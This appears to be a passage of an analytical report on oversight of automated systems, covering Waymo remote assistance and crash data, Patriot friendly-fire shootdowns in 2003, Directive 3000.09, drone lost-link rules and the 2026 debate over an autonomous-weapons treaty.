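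No federal standards govern remote assistance, so companies set their own staffing levels. Markey (2026) has asked NHTSA to investigate, though he accepts that remote helpers may be an important safeguard.

### Advice and remote driving

Remote advice worked as intended after a collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. A nine-year-old ran into the road from between queuing cars near her school, and a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped almost immediately and the girl walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road, whereas the Cruise car had pulled over before anyone could check on the pedestrian.

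The collision happened too quickly for the remote agent to prevent it. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been more cautious near a school at drop-off time (*PE26001 Open Resume*, 2026).

Most robotaxi companies allow remote staff only to advise the car. Tesla told Markey that its staff can also drive one remotely, at up to 10 mph. This could rescue a car that is stuck because its software can't handle a situation even with advice. But a delay in the connection then directly affects the steering and brakes. When an agent only gives advice, the car can still brake for a cyclist while it waits for an answer.

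Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. For remote assistance, Waymo reported an average delay of 150 milliseconds each way for agents in the United States and 250 for those overseas, who make up half of its remote workforce. May Mobility, a smaller company, reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. Tesla didn't provide a figure.

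At 10 mph a car covers about 4.5 metres per second. If the picture takes 300 milliseconds to reach the remote driver and the command takes as long to return, the car travels 2.7 metres during the delay. It travels further while the driver reacts and the car brakes. At 30 mph the car would travel 8 metres during the same delay, so Tesla's speed limit makes sense. Even at 10 mph, a remote driver could easily hit a person who steps out close to the car, unless the car's own emergency braking stays on.

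### Waymo's record against human drivers

These failures occurred in a fleet with a very good crash record. Waymo reports that its cars have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death per mile than human drivers are estimated to have in the same places.

Chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference. If human drivers would have had 60 of these crashes (an invented figure) over the same distance in which Waymo had 3, the true reduction would probably lie between 85% and 99%.

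The choice of human benchmark is more open to dispute, and Waymo makes the comparison itself. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or in old cars without modern safety features. If sober, alert drivers in new cars have half as many serious crashes as the average, Waymo still has 90% fewer than they do. Police records also miss many minor crashes, so the human rate for those is uncertain, but this matters much less for serious injuries.

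The record also combines many versions of the software, and miles driven by older versions are weaker evidence about the newest one. For example, the August 2025 update introduced the school bus fault into a fleet that had already driven many miles without it.

Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour, such as passing a stopped school bus, when it doesn't cause a crash. Waymo's chief safety officer says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. This may be true, since five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, four of them before the Waymo. A proper comparison would need violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for Waymos and for human drivers in the same city.

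An excellent average can also hide poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose freeway work zones account for 1 mile in 1,000, and a Waymo is ten times as dangerous as a human driver there but 95% safer everywhere else. It would still be 94% safer overall. So California could be right to keep Waymo off the freeways even if its cars prevent many injuries on city streets.

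## Patriot missile batteries in 2003 and the operator's veto

A Patriot battery defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. Its crew mostly sees symbols that a computer has attached to radar tracks, whereas the remote agent in Austin could see the school bus through the car's cameras. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, though in both cases a human had the power to stop the shot.

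### What the battery does by itself

Patriot's computer tracks the objects its radar detects and classifies each one by its flight path and other characteristics. A ballistic missile's predicted impact point helps determine whether to intercept it. In 2003, Patriots did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were predicted to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

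In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, thinks near-total automation was reasonable for Safeguard because almost any risk of error would have been acceptable in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and its rules were too "brittle" to handle ambiguous cases. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

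Ballistic missiles changed this because they leave too little time for people to work through each step of an interception. A missile falling at 1,500 metres per second covers 30 kilometres in 20 seconds. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley thinks the Army was too pleased with the results. It went on to rely on automatic mode while training operators less and putting less experienced crews in charge.

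### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They sent the object an electronic identification query, got no answer and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

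The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry, which found several things wrong:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, so they were very broad, and the Tornado's descent met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected what Iraq was known to have.
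- The Tornado should have answered the query automatically through its identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The system had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments didn't show. There is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the whole flight.
- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.
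- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of air traffic.

The missing reply was one of the computer's criteria for a hostile missile, and a reply also seems to have been the crew's only quick way to check the computer. According to the inquiry, a reply to the encrypted query would have prevented both the classification and the shot. The computer's classification, the IFF system and the human operator therefore weren't really independent, although Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, counts them as three independent safeguards that all failed.

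The crew's one useful option was to wait. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It found no negligence, as American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported.

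Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready.

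On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, this was a false track caused by radar interference. The tactical director at the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

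With the computers in automatic mode, an order to get ready was also an order to fire. The new safeguard was therefore safe only if the director remembered this under pressure.

CENTCOM instead found that two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each site's report made the others more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, describes a mechanism that might partly reconcile the two accounts. When Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks, so radars following the jet may have created the track that led to its pilot's death. The accounts still disagree about whether anyone meant to fire.

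On either account, agreement between the batteries was weak evidence of a real missile, because they had the same kind of radar and software. Better connections might have saved the Tornado's crew, but in this case the connections between batteries spread the error. An identification query wouldn't have helped much either, since neither a false track nor a real missile would have produced a reply.

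An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Was a human in control?

A human was formally in control when the Patriot shot down the Tornado. Scharre reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so it would not have fired without the crew's approval. But the crew had little basis for refusing, because the computer had classified the object and they had been trained to trust its classification.

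Believing it may have seemed reasonable, since the system was almost always right about friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is one in 20,500. But there were so few enemy missiles that these rare errors made up a large share of the shots. Patriots engaged nine real ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft:

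share of engagements that were mistakes = 2 ÷ (9 + 2) ≈ 18%

To bring that share down to 1%, the system could have shot at only about one friendly flight in 450,000. The anti-radiation label had an even worse record, because the only one of the 11 engagements that relied on it was against the Tornado, a friendly aircraft.

A crew that knew these numbers would have had good reason to be more suspicious, but couldn't have identified the mistakes by suspicion alone. Suppose an operator who sees only the computer's label refuses half of the 11 shots at random. On average, this saves one aircraft and lets four or five missiles through. Suppose the operator also has a picture of the air traffic from other radars, which correctly identifies 90% of friendly aircraft but mistakes 1% of missiles for friendly aircraft. An operator who used it to decide would save an average of 1.8 of the two aircraft,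 with only about a 9% chance of letting any missile through. These percentages are invented, but they show that the value of a veto comes almost entirely from information the computer hasn't already used.

Patriot crews had little information of this kind. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, the Air Force's radar aircraft and the Navy's ships were far from routinely sharing what they detected, and that a battery could be "very much alone". It also found that the encrypted IFF system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

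Some of the fault lay even further from the crew. Ding, citing Scharre, writes that operational tests had already shown Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operators' training. Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode, and after the war an Army investigator told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened.

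American rules had long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but Hawley thinks the requirement often meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

Scharre gives the human operators more credit. People noticed that something was wrong after each shootdown and restrained the system, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have kept shooting at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. This helped, although the restraint after the first accident didn't prevent the second. The people in charge were much better at correcting a pattern of errors over several days than a crew was at catching a single error in a minute.

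### The Vincennes

More human judgement doesn't necessarily help. On 3 July 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. About four minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on radar and the decision to fire.

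The official investigation blamed human error, including stress. One theory was "scenario fulfilment", in which people expecting an attack unconsciously fit the evidence to that expectation. Ding puts more weight on the displays. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators in the middle of a battle had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator during development.

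The crew may also have been looking at the wrong aircraft. According to one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. When someone looked up the old number, they would have received correct data about a descending aircraft. Or someone may have misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude. Investigators have not settled which explanation is right.

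An automatic check on whether the aircraft was climbing might have saved flight 655. But the Tornado really was descending, which helped lead Patriot's computer to mistake it for a missile. Displaying the climb rate would have helped the Vincennes crew, who misread correct data. The Patriot crew read the label correctly, but the label was wrong, so an independent source of identification would have helped them.

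### The cost of not firing

A veto can only prevent a shot, so it doesn't help when the system fails to fire, as a Patriot battery did at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The Scud it should have intercepted hit an American barracks and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software had grown as the computer ran, until the system could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Ding reports that specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

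Patriot did much better against ballistic missiles in 2003. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. If one in ten such missiles would otherwise have killed as many people as the Scud at Dhahran, Patriot saved about 25 lives, compared with the three people it killed. The one-in-ten rate is a guess, but the benefit was probably larger than the harm.

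That is a good argument for having Patriot, but a weak defence of how the Army used it. Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles could have saved the Tornado without affecting the defence against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board thought the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks, but this campaign had more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged. Hawley still supports near-autonomous operation against a large salvo, because operators who checked every target would be overwhelmed.

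Hesitation can also be deadly with slower targets. In January 2024 a drone killed American troops at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reported preliminary indications that the defenders had mistaken it for an American drone returning to base.

### What changed, and what still goes wrong

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This was a crude fallback, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can be given. Hawley says it effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and luckily Iraq fired no more missiles that needed intercepting.

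The British inquiry's recommendations led to work on a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check after take-off. The US Army added oversight of firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote that, as of 2017, training was not much longer than before and crews still made similar mistakes in tests when something unexpected happened.

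Other forces have also continued to shoot at their own side. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Both aviators in the destroyed jet survived. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reported that a Navy investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

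Congressional Research Service data confirm that friendly fire destroyed three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran (Valduga, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, 2026). Early reports disagreed about whether a Kuwaiti Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible (New Lines Magazine, *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, 2026), so the case is poor evidence about automation. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot had to eject near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Scripps News, *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'*, 2026).

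## Rules for autonomous weapons that meet an unexpected case

A radiotherapy machine that meets an unhandled case can simply switch off its beam. A weapon can hold its fire, which usually spares lives, but if a defensive weapon does so, the people it protects may die. When commanders stopped Patriot batteries from firing without permission in 2003, friendly aircraft became safer, but troops on the ground had less protection from missiles.

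### What counts as a safe failure

Suppose there is a probability *p* that an approaching object is a real threat. If it is and the weapon doesn't fire, an average of *L* people die. If it isn't and the weapon fires, *F* people die. On average, firing costs fewer lives if:

*p* > *F* ÷ (*L* + *F*)

For a battery guarding a barracks, *L* might be 5 and *F* might be 2 (the crew of a friendly jet). The battery should fire if the object is more than 29% likely to be a missile. For a drone hunting supply lorries, waiting does little harm because another drone can attack the same lorry tomorrow. If *L* is 0.1 and *F* is 4, the drone should attack only if its target is at least about 98% likely to be a supply lorry. These numbers are invented, and armies don't value every life equally, but "hold fire when unsure" is a much better rule for the drone than for the battery.

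A munition already in flight can't simply stop, because it has to come down somewhere. Designers have several options.

| Fallback | What the munition does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Abort command | Breaks off when the operator orders it to | Needs a working link and an operator who has noticed the mistake |
| Diversion | Flies to empty ground with its warhead disarmed | Needs to know where it is, and leaves explosives behind |
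| Self-destruction | Blows itself up away from the target | Fragments may hit someone |
| Self-deactivation | Becomes inert when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out | Stays dangerous until then |
| Limits on area and time | Doesn't attack outside a set area or after a set time | Can still hit the wrong target within the limits |

International law already limits failure rates for one kind of weapon. A 1996 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At most 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. So if 10% fail to destroy themselves, a backup has to disable at least 99 of every 100 of those. The backup is typically a battery that runs down, which is a good fallback because it needs no link, sensor or decision.

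A time limit is also more robust than an area limit. A drone usually gets its position from satellite signals, which the enemy can jam or fake. If the drone's position reading is wrong, it can attack outside its permitted area without detecting a problem. A clock inside the drone is much harder to interfere with. If a drone flies at 100 km/h and must stop within six minutes of losing contact, it can't attack anything more than 10 kilometres from where it lost contact, even without a reliable position reading.

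### Why jamming favours weapons that need no link

An operator can cancel a drone's attack only while the radio link works. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a jammer near the target has an advantage. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 500 metres from it, a jammer of equal power reaches the drone 400 times as strongly:

(10,000 ÷ 500)² = 400

Directional antennas and frequency changes help the operator keep the link to the drone, but losing it still becomes more likely as the drone approaches its target. The link therefore tends to fail near the end of the attack, when the operator would have the best view of what the drone is about to hit.

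The simplest rule for a drone that loses its link to the operator is to break off the attack. But then the enemy can stop every attack with a jammer, so armies have a strong reason to want another rule. Suppose jamming cuts the link in 80% of attacks, and drones hit their targets 70% of the time with a working link and 50% of the time alone. If drones always break off when they lose the link, 14% of attacks succeed, and the army needs about seven drones for each hit. If they continue, 54% succeed, and it needs about two. These figures are invented, but the gap would be large under any heavy jamming.

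A drone's behavior when it continues matters a great deal. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes several real weapons that can keep going.

| After losing the link | What a human has decided | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The drone pursues a target the operator has already chosen | Which target to attack | Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 |
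| The drone picks among targets in a group the operator has chosen | Which group to attack | Ukraine's quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb, a raid on Russian airfields in June 2025 |
| The drone finds its own target | Only to launch | Russia's V2U, according to Ukrainian intelligence |

Evidence about fully autonomous weapons is often disputed. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

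A drone that finishes an attack on a chosen target seems much less worrying than one that looks for its own. A human has seen the target, and if the link fails two seconds before impact, the operator would hardly have had time to spot a mistake and cancel anyway. But the human decision becomes less useful as it gets older. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 40 km/h a tank can travel 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 560 square kilometres. If the drones search that circle for tanks, it is hard to say that a human selected the ones they find.

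Jamming doesn't make autonomy inevitable, because operators can control a drone through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. Both sides in Ukraine fly such drones, but the cable limits their range and can snag, so they suit only some attacks.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

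The directive bans neither kind. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it doesn't define. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances.

Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and look for behaviour nobody anticipated. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and there must be clear procedures for switching functions off. The weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing.

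This last rule is a sensible fallback, but it works only if the weapon can detect that it is outside its limits. It wouldn't have saved the Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot's computer had misidentified an aircraft that was well within the area it was defending. Jamming can also cut a drone off from further operator input, so its only option is to give up if it can't meet its limits. If it is still within them, the rule lets it carry on.

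The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that a weapon with a lost or degraded communications link would not select and attack new targets by itself. The 2023 version has no separate rule for lost links. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failure.

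The change may matter less than it seems, because a drone meant to choose new targets after losing contact would count as autonomous under the 2023 definitions and would normally need approval from senior officials. Still, the old rule was useful because engineers could test compliance directly by cutting the link and watching what the weapon did.

### Who has to approve a weapon

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Pentagon's head of research joins them for the first review and its head of acquisition for the second. They check the weapon's legality, the test plans or results, the training, and the risks to anyone who isn't a target. A modified weapon needs a new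 review if changes to its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures take it outside what the officials approved.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Neither do weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones against very fast or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and an operator can intervene. A new version of Patriot would seem to qualify. The exemption makes some sense, since holding fire can be deadly and people may have no time to approve each shot. But it relies on operators intervening usefully, and Patriot crews in 2003 mostly lacked the information to do that.

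The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent. It also points out that the directive doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest version the Pentagon has published.

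Congress may write some of these rules into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill would make the existing review process a legal requirement. Weapons would also need a way for operators to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe mechanism for manual control, and records of how they selected targets. Requiring manual control is reasonable for a gun on a ship, but operators can't take control of a drone whose communications are jammed. The bill would be clearer if it also specified what a weapon must do when operators lose contact with it.

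### Testing against an enemy

Unlike civil aviation rules, Directive 3000.09 sets no numerical limit on the failure rate. Under the directive, the Pentagon must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it doesn't have to stop attacking altogether.

A numerical failure rate would be harder to justify for a weapon than for an airliner, because an enemy tries to make combat differ from the conditions in which the weapon was tested. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 3,000 trials, its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, by the same formula as for aircraft software, but only if combat resembles the trials.

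Suppose image-recognition software misidentifies one vehicle in 10,000 in ordinary traffic because of an unusual pattern of shadows. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every vehicle, and the software will then fail nearly every time. The flaw on Qantas 72 rarely caused trouble partly because nobody was trying to trigger it. An enemy who knew about it and could feed false data to the aircraft could have triggered it at will.

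Most countermeasures are meant to make a weapon miss, and a missile that hits an inflatable tank probably kills nobody. Countermeasures endanger bystanders more when they redirect an attack, for example when false satellite signals shift a drone's permitted area onto a village.

Because the enemy adapts, the directive requires tests to show, before a weapon enters service, that its developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Civil regulators don't emphasise this. After Qantas 72, Airbus and its regulators needed more than two years to get corrected software certified for most A330s, and an army at war can't wait that long. But quick repairs are risky, as the Ivenix infusion pump recalls showed. The directive also requires further testing after each change to make sure that critical safety features still work.

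The Pentagon also approves its own weapons, whereas an aircraft manufacturer needs approval from an outside regulator. The Pentagon's internal checks therefore matter more, and there are signs that they are weak. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the proposed funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April. The office in charge had filled only 3 of 10 positions by February, and the council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).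 Officials acknowledged that AI weapons and other projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

The directive relies on process to justify confidence in weapons, much as certification does for aircraft, and this works only if people carry out the process. Even so, unfinished paperwork doesn't prove that any particular weapon is unsafe.

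The Senate committee's draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This seems like one of its most useful ideas. The investigators of Air France 447 learned a great deal from similar flights that landed safely, and a weapons programme can also learn from a drone that nearly attacked the wrong vehicle.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disagreed about several uses of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, including in fully autonomous weapons. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that leading AI models were not yet reliable enough to run such weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk, though Anthropic didn't reject the weapons in principle. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose.

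Anthropic's argument about reliability is plausible. Nobody seems to have published a failure rate for a general-purpose model selecting targets in combat, let alone against an enemy trying to fool it.

The Pentagon's best reply is that it should decide, because it has its own tests and reviews, knows how it would use a weapon, and can't safely depend on a supplier that might withdraw a product during a war. The White House sided with the Pentagon in its June memorandum, which orders agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade, or prevent the use of an AI system that troops rely on.

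Both arguments can be right, because the military can have the authority to decide even if the model is too unreliable for the job. Directive 3000.09 doesn't resolve the disagreement about reliability, because it sets no maximum failure rate for a model.

### Should there be a treaty?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has argued since 2021 for new binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack, as well as human supervision and the ability to intervene. In a November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch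 warned that without decisive action, civilians would be dangerously exposed to rapidly advancing technology.

Jamming is one of the best arguments for a treaty. An army whose drones abort when they lose contact is at a disadvantage against an army whose drones don't, so each has a reason to drop the restriction even if both would prefer to keep it. A government can also waive or rewrite its own policy at any time. A treaty could reduce the disadvantage of restraint by applying the same limits to both sides, and states have already agreed on detailed technical limits for a weapon in the mine protocol.

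Compliance is hard to check because whether a drone is autonomous may depend on a software setting. According to Just Security, the Altius 600 and 700 drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but an operator reportedly has to approve each attack. An inspector could count these drones but couldn't tell how an army would configure them in a war. Records of target selection might reveal a violation afterwards, if the army kept them and agreed to share them.

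Governments that prefer existing law can point out that it already forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, whatever the weapon, and that it applies to the people who decide to use the weapon. A new rule might be too rigid. For example, requiring a human to approve each shot could be right for a drone that targets lorries but disastrous for an air-defence battery facing a salvo of missiles. States also haven't agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, which makes it hard to write a ban that everyone would interpret the same way.

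This is a good argument against a single rule for all weapons, but not against different rules for different kinds. Existing law also works less well when nobody clearly made the decision that went wrong. If the swarm in Just Security's example attacks the wrong vehicles after the tanks have scattered, the commander will have approved a different target, and the software can't be held responsible.

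Some supporters of autonomy argue that it could save civilians. The White House memorandum mentions "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made a stronger version of this argument. He argues that a robot can wait for more information before it fires because it doesn't have to protect its own life, and that it doesn't get frightened or angry.

The Tornado shootdown partly supports Arkin's argument. Waiting would probably have prevented it, but the Patriot crew feared for their own lives. A battery with nobody inside could have waited longer. But waiting would still have risked the loss of an expensive radar, and a commander might well program the battery not to wait for that reason.

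Waymo's record shows that a machine can cause far fewer serious injuries than people do, so human control is not always safer. But no similar record is public for autonomous weapons, and armies have strong reasons to keep failures secret.

### Geneva and Shenzhen

Members of the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for a review conference. Experts had discussed autonomous weapons under the convention for more than a decade, and the UN had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, a group that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states in favor of one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

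The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because of opposition from the United States and Russia, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most support. The experts will instead keep drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for landmines in 1997, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

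Presidents Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen the same month. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump mentioned agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" without explaining what they would be, while the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

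Even if it were written down, Bessent's version would not solve the main problem. A commander who launches a drone has taken part in a military decision, whether the drone attacks the target the commander chose or loses contact and picks another.
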